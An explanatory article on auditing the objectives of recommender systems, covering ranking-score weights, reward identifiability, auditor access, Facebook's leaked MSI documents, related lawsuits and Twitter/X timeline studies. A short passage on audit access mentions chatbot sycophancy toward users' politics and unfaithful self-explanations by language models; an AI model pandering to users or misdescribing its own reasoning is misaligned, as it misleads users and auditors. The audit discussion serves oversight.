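# Auditing what deployed AI systems are optimised for, when access to proprietary systems is compelled

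## What it means for a system to be optimised for something, and how an outsider can check

An audit of an AI system systematically checks the system, or how its owner built it, against criteria the auditor sets in advance. Many audits look for a particular harm, such as a hiring tool rejecting women more often than men. An audit of objectives looks for the quantity that a company has built, trained or tuned its system to increase. That quantity is the system's objective, and it may differ from the company's stated purpose for the system.

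Auditors have the longest experience with recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the posts, videos or search results a user sees. Companies keep many details private, but the general design is known. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed it from company blog posts, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents. A large platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast, rough model then picks about 500 candidates from possibly millions of items. A slower, more accurate model helps produce a ranking score for each candidate, and the platform sorts the candidates by that score. Finally, the platform adjusts the top of the list, for instance so that a single author does not fill the screen.

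### Five meanings of "optimised for"

A company, a regulator and a researcher may mean different things when they say a feed is "optimised for" something: its stated purpose, its training target, the weights in its ranking score, its launch metric, or a regularity in what the finished system does. YouTube is a convenient example because its engineers have described its ranking in print.

The stated purpose is what the company says the system is for. On its website, YouTube describes the core job of recommendations as helping people "find the videos they want to watch and that will give them value".

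The training target is the quantity that a model learns to predict from past data. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) described one model that picks candidate videos and another that ranks them. According to a 2016 summary of the paper, the ranking model learned to predict expected watch time from data that paired each video a user had clicked on with the minutes the user then spent on it. According to Thorburn and colleagues, engineers train such models for accurate prediction, so even a model that predicts viewing perfectly does not increase it by itself. Viewing increases when the platform puts the videos with the highest predictions at the top.

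Designers use weights when a system has several predictions to combine. By 2019, YouTube's engineers were working with multiple competing objectives (Kumthekar, Nath and colleagues, *Recommending What Video to Watch Next*, 2019). Their model made separate predictions about engagement (recorded actions such as watching and liking) and satisfaction (for example, the rating a user would give). The engineers combined these predictions using weights they tuned by hand, according to KDnuggets' *How YouTube is Recommending Your Next Video* (2019).

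The launch metric is the measure a company uses to decide whether to keep a change. Companies usually take it from an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others stay on the old one. The YouTube engineers wrote in their 2016 paper that they relied on these live experiments for the final decision, that they tracked click-through rate, watch time and many other measures, and that the live results did not always agree with tests on stored data. A company could therefore reject a model that did better on its training target.

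The remaining thing to check is how the finished system behaves, which may not be what anyone intended. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan writes in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that before 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how likely users were to click on them, and misleading or sexualised thumbnails spread across the site. YouTube then switched to watch time. In a 2021 post on its blog, the company said that views immediately fell by 20 per cent, and that it accepted the loss because it thought the change served viewers better. It later decided that watch time was not good enough either, because people regret some of the hours they spend watching, and began surveying users about which videos had been worth their time.

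This account of YouTube's history comes from its own staff and one outside expert, and its parts date from different years. Still, a company could have kept the same stated purpose through all these changes. "Value to viewers" is compatible with clicks, minutes watched and survey answers, because each is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that is harder to measure. Narayanan explains that platforms rely heavily on proxies because a goal such as keeping users happy for years doesn't help an algorithm choose the next post, whereas engagement produces feedback on every post in the feed.

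### The ranking score, worked through

In most large feeds the ranking score is, at its core, a weighted sum:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that this user will take a certain action on this item, such as liking it or replying to it. Each w is a weight, the multiplier that sets how much the action counts. *How TikTok reads your mind*, a 2021 New York Times column by Smith, made TikTok's version public by reporting on an internal document. In the simplified form that Gizmodo reprinted, the score adds up terms for likes, comments, whether the user plays the video, and expected playing time, each multiplied by its own value. The same document listed four goals for the algorithm, none of which is a term in the formula: user value, long-term user value, creator value and platform value.

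Two invented posts show how much depends on the weights. Post A has a 0.10 probability of a like and a 0.01 probability of a reply. Post B, which is more provoking, has a 0.04 probability of a like and a 0.03 probability of a reply. The weight on likes stays at 1.

| Weight on replies | Score of A | Score of B | On top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = 0.11 | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 | A |
| 3 | 0.10 + 0.03 = 0.13 | 0.04 + 0.09 = 0.13 | tie |
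| 10 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | 0.04 + 0.30 = 0.34 | B |

The two posts score equally when 0.10 + 0.01w = 0.04 + 0.03w, where w is the reply weight, so their order changes at w = 3. The posts, the users' habits and the prediction model are the same in every row, so the change in which post people see first comes only from the reply weight, a single number in a configuration file.

Choosing that number well is hard. *Choosing the Right Weights* (2023) identifies three properties of an action that bear on its weight. The first is how faithfully the action reflects what the user values. People click on good and bad items alike, for example, but tend to save their likes for good ones. The other two are how noisy the predictions of that action are and how easily producers can game it by adapting their posts to whatever scores well. Weights can be negative for actions such as asking to see fewer posts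 of a kind, and some platforms set weights separately for each user. According to Thorburn and colleagues, some companies, including Google and LinkedIn, let an algorithm choose the weights to raise one overriding measure, such as retention (whether users come back).

### Why behaviour alone leaves the objective open

If the like weight is 1, an outsider who knows the four probabilities and sees B above A can conclude only that the reply weight exceeds 3. It could be 4 or 400. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits more than one hypothesis.

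With enough further comparisons, an outsider could estimate the reply weight closely. For example, if a post C, with a probability of 0.20 for a like and 0.01 for a reply, appears above B, the reply weight must be below 8. But a real outsider does not see the probabilities, which exist only inside the platform. B might rank above A because replies have a high weight, because the model predicted more likes for B than the outsider guessed, or because a later step moved A down for having the same author as the post before it. Most platforms also add terms unrelated to engagement, such as a penalty for probable low-quality news.

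Computer scientists have studied a more general form of the problem. In reinforcement learning, a program uses a numerical reward to learn which action to take in each situation, and the rule it learns is called its policy. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from the policy to the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterised all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. They identified a key issue, which they called degeneracy: a large set of reward functions can make the same policy optimal. To choose among them, they proposed rules of thumb that favour the reward under which the observed policy stands out most clearly from worse ones.

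Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave three reasons why there may be infinitely many candidates. First, a constant reward makes every behaviour optimal. If both weights are zero, posts A and B tie and either order is optimal. Second, multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change which behaviour is optimal, so weights of 5 and 50 sort every feed as weights of 1 and 10 do. Third, the observed behaviour may be optimal under two quite different rewards, just as reply weights of 4 and 400 both put B first.

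More observations do not always remove this ambiguity. In a numerical experiment in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021), the search for the reward started with full information about the optimal policy and how the environment responds to each action. From six random starting points, the search arrived at rewards whose optimal policy was close to the true one, but the ambiguity about the reward remained. Statistical error could not be the cause, because there was no sampling. Skalse and colleagues (2022) observe in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that a common response is to add assumptions until only one reward fits. An auditor can do the same, but then has to defend those assumptions against a company that knows the true reward and may have reasons to dispute them.

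The theory fits feeds only loosely, because its basic version assumes that the observed behaviour is optimal, and feeds are far from optimal. Narayanan reports that users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of the posts an algorithm recommends on most platforms, and with a little over 5 per cent on TikTok. A single odd recommendation is therefore weak evidence, and auditors need averages over many users. Observation is still useful even though it cannot determine the exact weights. Seeing B above A rules out every reply weight below 3, and if the company has said publicly that likes and replies count equally, this casts doubt on that statement.

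An outsider who knew the weights would still not know why the company chose them. A company might weight replies at 10 because it values conversation, or because its tests found that people who receive replies open the app more often, and the feed would look the same either way. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) sorts the possible objectives behind a platform's recommendations into sixteen categories, including independent advice to the user, retention, the creation of advertising space, and ideological influence. It describes an "inferential gap" between the design choices an outsider might observe and the objectives behind them.

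### What each kind of access can reach

An auditor's access to a system determines how much of the gap they can close. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. With black-box access, an auditor can feed inputs to a system and observe the outputs. With white-box access, they can also examine the model's parameters and internal computations, and with grey-box access, only some of these. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) added "outside-the-box" access to information about how a company developed and deployed the system, including code, documentation, training data and the results of internal tests.

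When Casper and colleagues wrote, the companies behind the leading AI models gave outside auditors little beyond black-box access in voluntary audits, as far as the public knew. Google, lobbying over the draft EU AI Act in 2021, had claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system than access to its source code, which Casper and colleagues called unsubstantiated. They argued against relying on black-box access. A system has too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors can find failures among the inputs they think to try but cannot prove that there are no others. A developer who knows the test questions can also adjust the answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the system for its reasons does not help much, because language models' explanations of their own decisions tend not to match the process that produced those decisions.

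One example is sycophancy, the tendency of a chatbot to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor with black-box access can only collect conversations with conservative and liberal users and look for pandering. With white-box access, the auditor can also test whether a classifier can detect a user's politics from the model's internal state. If no classifier can, political pandering is much less likely, and no number of sample conversations could give equally strong evidence.

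Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, took a more favourable view of black-box access. They argued that an output undeniably comes from the system, whereas other evidence is less conclusive. Black-box tests also cost less, can be reused on later versions of a system, and don't expose the company's technology. They concluded that auditors should have at least black-box access, and more when the audit question requires it. The two papers agree more than their titles suggest, because Cen and Alur concede that black-box audits cannot establish what developers intended.

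That concession matters a great deal for an audit of objectives, because three of the five meanings (training target, weights and launch metric) concern decisions inside the company. Feeds are harder still to audit because they depend on the user's whole history and on what other people posted that day. Anyone can ask a chatbot the same question twice, but researchers have to create fake accounts or recruit real users to observe a feed. The table shows how the main kinds of access relate to the five meanings.

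| Access | What it can reach | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Regularities in behaviour | Which weights, predictions or later adjustments produced them |
| User data (what people saw, did and answered in surveys) | Regularities across real users; the distance between what people click on and what they say they want | The same, plus the company's reasons |
| Code | The form of the score; the training target, if the training code is there | The weights, if the company stores them elsewhere; whether this code is what runs |
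| Weights in the live system | How much each predicted action counts | Why the company chose them |
| Internal documents | The purpose as staff understand it; the training target; the launch metric and past decisions based on it | Whether the running system matches the documents |
| Staff | The reasons behind targets, weights and launches; practice that nobody wrote down | Whatever staff forget or hold back |

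The table lists code and weights separately because an auditor may receive one without the other. X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its ranking code, and Bekavac and Mayer (2026) found that the 2025 release lets an outsider learn which actions the system predicts but not which of them it rewards. In a chatbot, whatever training has instilled is spread across the language model's parameters, so an auditor can't read its objective from a short list of multipliers. White-box methods are especially useful for such models.

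Auditors have so far worked almost entirely from the top rows of the table. Bekavac and Mayer cite a 2025 review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which, a study of news apps, examined source code.

### Compelled access and trade secrets

Companies seldom volunteer what is in the lower rows, so outsiders rely heavily on compelled access to data, documents, code or staff that a law, regulator or court requires the owner to make available. The most ambitious scheme for online platforms is the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). Its strictest duties fall on very large online platforms, those that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as such. These platforms must assess the risks their services create for society, including risks from the design of their recommender systems. Regulators can demand explanations of how the systems work,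 and researchers vetted by a national regulator can apply for non-public data. Companies can invoke trade secrets against these powers. A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its holder takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Bekavac and Mayer note that platforms treat ranking logic, weights and the settings of their experiments as confidential, partly for commercial reasons and partly because spammers could exploit some of the details. Narayanan doubts the commercial reason. He argues that greater openness would carry no competitive risk, because the big platforms' algorithms closely resemble one another and their engineers already discuss them openly at conferences. Casper and colleagues suggested ways to give auditors access while protecting secrets, including secure rooms on the company's premises and confidentiality duties like those that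 bind financial auditors.

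## Facebook's Meaningful Social Interactions formula: evidence from internal documents

Much of what outsiders know about how Facebook set the weights in its feed comes from a leak rather than a legal order. In 2021 Frances Haugen, former lead product manager on Facebook's civic misinformation team, gave internal documents to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Her lawyers supplied Congress with redacted copies, which 17 US news organisations then obtained. CNN's *Internal Facebook documents revealed* puts the collection at more than ten thousand pages. The documents include notes in which staff explained the points system behind a January 2018 ranking change, and later memos about its effects.

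### What Facebook said the change was for

Facebook announced the change to News Feed, the personalised list of posts that users see when they open the site, on 11 January 2018. *Bringing People Closer Together* (Mosseri, 2018), written by the head of News Feed, explained that Facebook already used the number of reactions, comments and shares to decide how high a post appeared. Facebook would now also predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends, and show those higher. Posts from friends and family would become more prominent, and posts from publishers and businesses less so.

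Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, presented this as a sacrifice. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook, and he cited research finding that passive viewing, especially of video, was worse for well-being than interacting with other people. Internally, Facebook called the quantity it wanted to increase "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

In *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Wall Street Journal, 2021), Hagey and Horwitz found another motive in training videos and memos. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, people were writing fewer posts of their own, and staff feared that users might eventually leave. An employee gave both reasons in one training video, saying that the company had an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video, and adding, "People will probably leave the app if it's bad for them."

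A company can sincerely have both motives. They lead to different decisions only when a change would improve what people see but reduce how much they do on the site, so documents about such conflicts are the most informative.

### The points

Metz's CNN report *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* describes an internal note of 21 December 2017 with the final values for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
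|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| RSVP to an event | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment counted as significant if it had at least five tokens (roughly, words). A message or reshare could also qualify by including a photo or video. Facebook could then multiply the total by a number for the closeness of the two people: 0.5 if they were members of the same group, 0.3 if they were strangers. Hagey and Horwitz, who had access to the documents, give the same points for likes, reactions and comments but a different figure for an RSVP, 30.

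If the multiplier for friends was 1, which neither report states, a friend's like earned 1 point and a friend's emoji reaction 5, while a stranger's five-word comment earned more than either, at 30 × 0.3 = 9 points. Comments qualified by length, so an insult could earn as much as a kind comment. This weighting seems at odds with Facebook's own research. In a company survey of over 69,000 people in five countries, respondents found more meaning in whom they interacted with than in the type of interaction. Yet the points for type varied by a factor of 30, while the multipliers Metz reports would lower a score by a factor of about three at most.

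The note also recorded how the staff arrived at the numbers in a little over a month, which nobody could learn from code. Besides the surveys, they used experiments in which some posts received extra likes or comments to predict how many more posts people would write after getting such feedback. The 30 points for a comment therefore partly reflected the effect of comments on the supply of new posts, one of Facebook's concerns. A company spokeswoman told Metz that Facebook had tested the scale three times before launch, on some users and at various strengths, and that MSI was not a "sea change" because the ranking had already considered likes, comments and shares.

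These points may not be the weights in the ranking score. Hagey and Horwitz describe them as a system for measuring success, whereas *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), a Washington Post report, describes a ranking algorithm that valued reactions at five times a like. Facebook used MSI for both measurement and ranking. In its *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated plan from the leaked collection, staff listed MSI among the "core growth metrics" on which they would judge a test, and proposed removing one MSI prediction from the ranking. An auditor who had only the points would know what the teams were trying to raise, but not the exact calculation that ordered a given user's feed.

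### How Facebook judged the result

The change largely worked by the company's own measures. Hagey and Horwitz report that in August 2018 tests it slowed the fall in comments and mostly improved the number of daily users. Time spent on the platform declined, as Zuckerberg had predicted. However, a November 2019 research note described by Metz listed time spent looking at News Feed, along with revenue, among the measures that rose during 2018. Both can be true because the first figure covers the whole platform and the second only the feed, but the rise makes the change look like less of a sacrifice.

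According to the same note, staff found in April 2018 that relying on MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and they concluded that Facebook could make up the loss by recommending more video. By the end of September the company had identified 11 countries for a mixture of MSI and video. In early 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI "was no longer an effective tactic for growing sessions", meaning visits to Facebook. The January 2018 announcement had warned against video. If Facebook had wanted meaningful interaction for its own sake, it would have accepted the drop in Indian users. The ranking team instead treated MSI as a means of bringing people back, and looked for other means where it failed. This is strong evidence about that team's goals, but weaker evidence about what Zuckerberg wanted in January 2018.

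Staff also knew early on about side effects. In surveys during the summer of 2018, many users said their feeds had got worse. That autumn BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his company's most divisive posts were the ones that spread. BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers and had an interest in complaining, but a Facebook researcher checked. In a November 2018 memo, the researcher reported that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the posts carrying them drew more negative comments, and that the same pattern held for 13 other popular publishers and domains. The researcher concluded that the financial incentives created by the algorithms did not appear to be "aligned with our mission".

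In April 2019 two researchers reported complaints from political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had raised the negative share of its posts from half to 80 per cent. Parties may prefer to blame an algorithm for their own tactics, so the estimate is weak evidence that the change caused the shift, though it is good evidence that the company had heard the complaint.

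Some problems came from how the weights combined with other parts of the system. Facebook could demote a post it judged harmful by halving its score. Merrill and Oremus report that the average post scored a few hundred, but in 2019 a data scientist discovered that scores had no upper limit, and a few posts reached a billion. Even after being halved, a score that high was enough to put a post at the top of the feed. An auditor reading a list of weights and demotions would have had little reason to suspect that a demotion could fail in this way.

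### Downstream interactions

Most terms in a ranking score concern the person looking at the feed. Facebook added a term based on its "downstream MSI" model, which predicted how likely people were to comment on or share a post as it passed down a chain of reshares. A high prediction moved the post up. If a user named Ben rarely comments on politics, the ordinary terms would give a political post a low score in his feed. But if his friends argue about politics, the downstream term could still lift the post, because they and their friends would probably respond if Ben reshared it.

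Facebook's data scientists tested reducing the downstream share term for posts about civic matters and health. Hagey and Horwitz report that the tests helped to limit the spread of false content, and that Facebook made the change for those two subjects in the spring of 2020. The integrity team, whose job was to improve the quality of content, then wanted to extend the change. Staff gave a practical reason in the *Big Levers* plan, which was that the software that labelled posts as civic missed many of them in countries at risk of violence, so a change limited to civic posts did not reach those posts. They proposed removing the term for all content in a month-long experiment covering most of the highest-risk countries outside the US. The plan also included tests of slowing fast-moving reshares and of demoting posts two or more reshares away from the original. Together the three tests would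 cover 3 per cent, with another 1 per cent as a control group.

Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these issues, presented the wider change to Zuckerberg and described his response in an April 2020 memo. "Mark doesn't think we could go broad", she wrote. She said he was open to testing it, but added, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact."

That sentence is probably the most useful in the collection for auditing objectives. It records a rule that Facebook would not launch a change to reduce false content if the change also caused a material loss of MSI. Someone with the full source code would have found the downstream term still in place, but would not have learned that the company had considered removing it or why it decided not to.

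The memo is one employee's account of a meeting, and the position it reports is conditional. Haugen told the Senate in October 2021, as Good Morning America reported, that Zuckerberg "chose to not remove downstream MSI in April of 2020". That describes the outcome fairly but omits his willingness to test. In August 2021 Facebook announced it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice president in charge of feed ranking, told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits.

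### The weight of anger

The documents also show how the weight of the angry reaction changed over three years. Merrill and Oremus date the changes as follows, with a like always worth 1.

| When | Angry reaction |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 |

In 2017 Facebook told the news site Mashable that reactions counted "a little more than likes", but in fact they counted five times as much. Outsiders can check this kind of public statement only if they have the actual weight.

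By 2019 Facebook's data scientists had found that angry reactions were much more frequent on posts with misinformation or low-quality news. In July 2019 staff began circulating a proposal to cut the value of several reactions to that of a like or to zero. The company dropped a worldwide version at the last minute because, as an employee later wrote, "the voice of caution won out by not trying to distinguish different reaction types". Another attempt later that year also failed. Further research then showed that people consistently disliked receiving angry reactions on their own posts, and Facebook lowered the value of all reactions to 1.5, then cut anger to zero and set "love" and "sad" at 2. Metz quotes an internal post that gives the planned date of this last change as around 1 October 2020, slightly later than the date in the Post.

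Metz also found some evidence of how the company chose zero over 0.5. In a July 2020 proposal, staff wrote that they had consulted the communications department to see whether one value was "more externally defendable".

After Facebook changed the anger weight, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less graphic violence, while their level of activity stayed the same, according to Merrill and Oremus. The feared trade-off therefore did not appear in this case. Facebook made other changes at about the same time, including no longer counting single-character comments, so the change to the anger weight may not explain all of the improvement.

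The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected that the Post had overemphasised anger, since "love" had the same weight and people used it 25 to 30 times as often. The totals support this objection. According to a 2020 document, users left 429 million angry reactions, 11 billion love reactions and 63 billion likes a week. At five points per angry or love reaction and one per like, anger would have added about 2 billion points, love 55 billion and likes 63 billion. But a feed ranks posts against one another, and angry reactions were concentrated on a minority of posts, so they can still determine whether those posts appear near the top despite being a small share of all points.

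### Meta's reply, and the limits of a leak

Facebook (now Meta) disputed the conclusions that reporters drew. A spokeswoman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) that they rested on "selected documents that are mischaracterized and devoid of any context". In a memo to staff, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*, the company said that research on well-being had heavily driven the MSI change and that it had refined the metric over time. It acknowledged that the change made people more likely to see posts from, for example, a "rogue uncle" with extreme views. But it argued that US polarisation had been rising for decades before social media, and had fallen in some countries where many people used social media.

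This is a reasonable answer to the charge that Facebook caused polarisation. Academics working with the company had already studied that question in experiments around the 2020 US election. But the answer has little bearing on what the ranking system was optimised for. A system can be built to raise comments and daily use whether or not it divides a country, and the memo did not dispute the points, the launch rule or the rejected proposals.

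The complaint about selection is stronger. Haugen chose what to disclose, so the collection could be missing a memo that explained a rejected proposal more favourably. The public also sees less than she did. Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin published several of the MSI notes in Gizmodo's *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, but withheld two parts of the main series as too sensitive. Many of the documents are posts by individual employees, whose colleagues sometimes disagreed in the comments.

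The leaked documents are also old. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) concerns later changes that pushed news down the feed. In the January 6th Committee's *Continued Interview of Frances Haugen* (2021), Haugen said Facebook would still steer people towards extreme content as long as MSI and downstream MSI remained core parts of the ranking, unless the company had made significant changes she was unaware of. The documents cannot show whether the ranking changed after they were leaked.

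Haugen's lawyers also filed eight complaints with the SEC. According to Gizmodo, one alleges that Zuckerberg misled investors in 2018 by announcing that Facebook would emphasise meaningful interactions over engagement. The allegation is understandable, since the documents show that MSI was largely a count of engagement with different weights, but this does not establish that the announcement was legally misleading.

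### What US courts have decided, and the EU case

In US lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents before a trial, and a court can order executives to testify, so litigation can compel the kind of evidence that Haugen volunteered. A central question in cases about children's use of social media is whether Meta set out to increase the time they spend on it. Cameron and colleagues note that Zuckerberg has denied before Congress that this was ever Facebook's goal. Mosseri's explanation of MSI in January 2018 is hard to reconcile with a complete denial. He told CNN that the company was "slightly overvaluing how much time people spend on our platform", so time spent did count in the ranking, although he did not describe a target.

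The first two verdicts came a day apart. On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million. WXXI News' *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) reports that the jurors found thousands of violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act. They agreed that Meta had made false or misleading statements and had unfairly exploited children's inexperience. The trial examined internal correspondence, but the clearest statement about an objective came from Linda Singer, a lawyer for the state, who told the court that the algorithms' output "is meant to be engagement and time spent for kids". That was her argument, and the jury could find Meta's statements misleading without deciding what its ranking was designed to increase. Meta's lawyer answered that the apps are designed to help people connect with friends and family. The company said it would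 appeal, and a judge had still to decide whether it had created a public nuisance.

In Los Angeles the next day, a jury found Meta and Google liable for harm to a 20-year-old woman, identified as Kaley, who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, the jurors found that the companies had negligently designed and run their platforms and had failed to warn users of risks they knew about. They awarded $6 million, half of it punitive, and held Meta responsible for 70 per cent. The jury was not unanimous, and both companies said they would appeal.

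The rules of the case kept it from dealing closely with the ranking. Under Section 230, a 1996 US law, platforms are generally not liable for what their users post, so the jurors had to disregard the content Kaley saw. Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial* reports that her lawyers focused on features such as endless feeds, autoplay and notifications, and had to prove only that negligence was a substantial factor in her harm. KIOS's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) summarises the verdict as finding that the companies deliberately built their apps to be addictive. Even on that reading, the jury judged the design of a whole product and did not identify a training target or a weight.

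In the largest case, 29 states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, alleging that it deliberately designed features to addict children and hid the dangers. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026. On 26 August, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to settle the claims of 47 states, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*. Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, had begun to testify the day before, but the settlement ended the trial before the jury could hear Zuckerberg questioned about the allegations. The settlement was not a finding that they were true.

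Under the proposed terms, Meta will put a hard cap on children's daily use, stop push notifications during weekday school hours and limit the display of like counts. An outsider can check rules like these from a child's account without knowing the weights in the ranking score. A daily cap also limits how far a feed can raise a child's viewing time, whatever the feed is optimised for.

The European Commission opened formal proceedings against Meta under the Digital Services Act in May 2024, partly over concern that the design of Facebook and Instagram, including their algorithms, may encourage addictive behaviour in children. Opening proceedings does not establish a breach, but it allows the Commission to demand documents about the systems Meta runs now, whereas Haugen's collection stops in 2021.

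## Experiments on the Twitter and X timeline: evidence from what users are shown

Researchers with neither a leak nor legal powers must work from the feed itself. Many have studied Twitter, which became X in July 2023, partly because it has offered two versions of the timeline. In one, an algorithm picks and orders the posts. The other, the chronological timeline, lists posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

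Studies of the timeline can measure the ranking's objective, the content it selects, or its effect on users, and these are easy to confuse. If people who use a ranked feed become angrier, the feed may have selected more angry posts, or it may have shown them ordinary coverage of a week of bad news. Even if it did select more angry posts, the company may only have rewarded replies, which angry posts attract, without giving anger itself any weight.

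### Four ways to observe a feed

A sock puppet is a fake account that a researcher programs to behave like a person. Meßmer and Degeling (2023), in *Auditing Recommender Systems*, note that researchers can run sock puppets without the platform's cooperation and control exactly what they do. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) describes 120 such accounts on X around the 2024 US presidential election, split equally into left-leaning, right-leaning, balanced, and neutral groups. The neutral accounts followed nobody. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) reports that right-leaning accounts benefited most when X showed the puppets posts from accounts they did not follow.

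The main source of error is that puppet accounts do not behave like real users. The researchers had theirs follow only media outlets, political figures and similar accounts, to keep other interests from affecting the results, whereas real users also follow athletes and relatives. Meßmer and Degeling add that a platform may detect the puppets and treat them differently.

With data donation, real users hand over records of what the platform showed them. The histories are genuine, but the researcher loses control, a weakness that *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) describes as a lack of isolation from other influences. If a donor's feed is full of conspiracy videos, the cause could be the ranking, the donor's subscriptions, or links from a friend. Some researchers combine the two methods. For *Assessing enactment of content regulation policies* (2023), a team ran the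 same list of videos and searches through volunteers' own YouTube accounts to test whether their existing histories led them to misinformation.

Volunteers can install a browser extension, a small program that records posts as they load. Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi (2023), in *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems*, combined data from an extension with data from Twitter and found that the ranking amplified emotionally charged and toxic tweets. The main error comes from missing users, because a desktop extension cannot record what people see in a phone app and many people will not install one.

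A randomised comparison assigns each person a feed by chance, so any difference between the groups that is too large to be luck must come from the feeds. This makes it the best method for establishing causes. But the result is always relative to a second feed, the baseline, and the choice of baseline is the main source of error. Most researchers use the chronological feed.

### Twitter's own control group

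Twitter ran the largest comparison of this kind. When it introduced its ranked timeline in 2016, it kept a random 1 per cent of accounts on the chronological version and compared them with a random 4 per cent on the ranked one. The chronological group alone had nearly 2 million daily active accounts. A team that included Twitter staff used these groups to study political tweets in *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), which PNAS published in 2022.

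The team calculated an amplification ratio for each set of tweets:

amplification = (share of ranked-feed users who saw any of the tweets ÷ share of chronological-feed users who did) − 1

If 6 per cent of the first group and 3 per cent of the second saw a party's tweets, the amplification is 100 per cent. The researchers calculated amplification for 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries, from April to August 2020. In six of the countries, the largest mainstream party of the right had higher amplification than its counterpart on the left. The gap was widest in Canada, where amplification was 167 per cent for the Conservatives and 43 per cent for the Liberals. In Britain the figures were 176 per cent for the Conservatives and 112 per cent for Labour, and in Germany there was no significant difference. Far-left and far-right parties generally had lower amplification than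 moderate ones.

When the team looked at politicians one by one, however, party made no significant difference. Both results can hold because politicians' audiences overlap. For example, two parties might each have two politicians, all four of whom reach the same 100 people on the chronological feed. Ranking then doubles each politician's audience to 200. If the two politicians in the first party gain the same 100 new readers, their party now reaches 200 people, an amplification of 100 per cent. If those in the second party gain different readers, their party reaches 300, an amplification of 200 per cent. The party figures therefore do not show that Twitter favoured each right-wing politician.

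This study measured which content the system selected. It gives information about the objective only because Twitter staff explained that the models learned to predict actions such as likes, retweets and replies. Even with that knowledge and a randomised experiment on millions of accounts, Huszár and colleagues could not say why the right gained more. They suggested that parties may use Twitter in different ways, and left the cause to later research.

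They also disclosed that Twitter had used differences between the two groups to improve the ranking, so the treatment had changed over the years, partly in response to the experiment. The figures are also out of date, since they describe a system from 2020, before Elon Musk bought the company.

### What users say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) worked without Twitter's help and also compared the timeline with users' stated preferences. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users through a crowd-working site. A Chrome extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline while an overlay hid them from view. At the same moment, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the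 tweets in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one on Twitter. Since each person rated both sets, differences between people cannot explain the results.

The table shows the average for the ranked timeline minus the average for the chronological timeline, in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread. By a common rule of thumb, a difference of 0.2 SD is small and 0.5 SD is medium.

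| Participants' answers | Difference (SD) |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger (political tweets only) | +0.75 |
| Tweet is partisan | +0.24 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader feels better about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader feels happy | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets (political tweets only) | −0.18 |

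News summaries of such work tend to omit the second-last row. Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose to the chronological ones. The exception was political tweets, where they slightly preferred the chronological ones.

Most of the table describes the content selected, but the rows about readers' feelings measure a momentary effect. The researchers had expected the ranked timeline to leave people happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings bring users back. People reported more happiness but also more anger, sadness and anxiety, which suggests that predicting a system's behaviour from its presumed objective can also fail.

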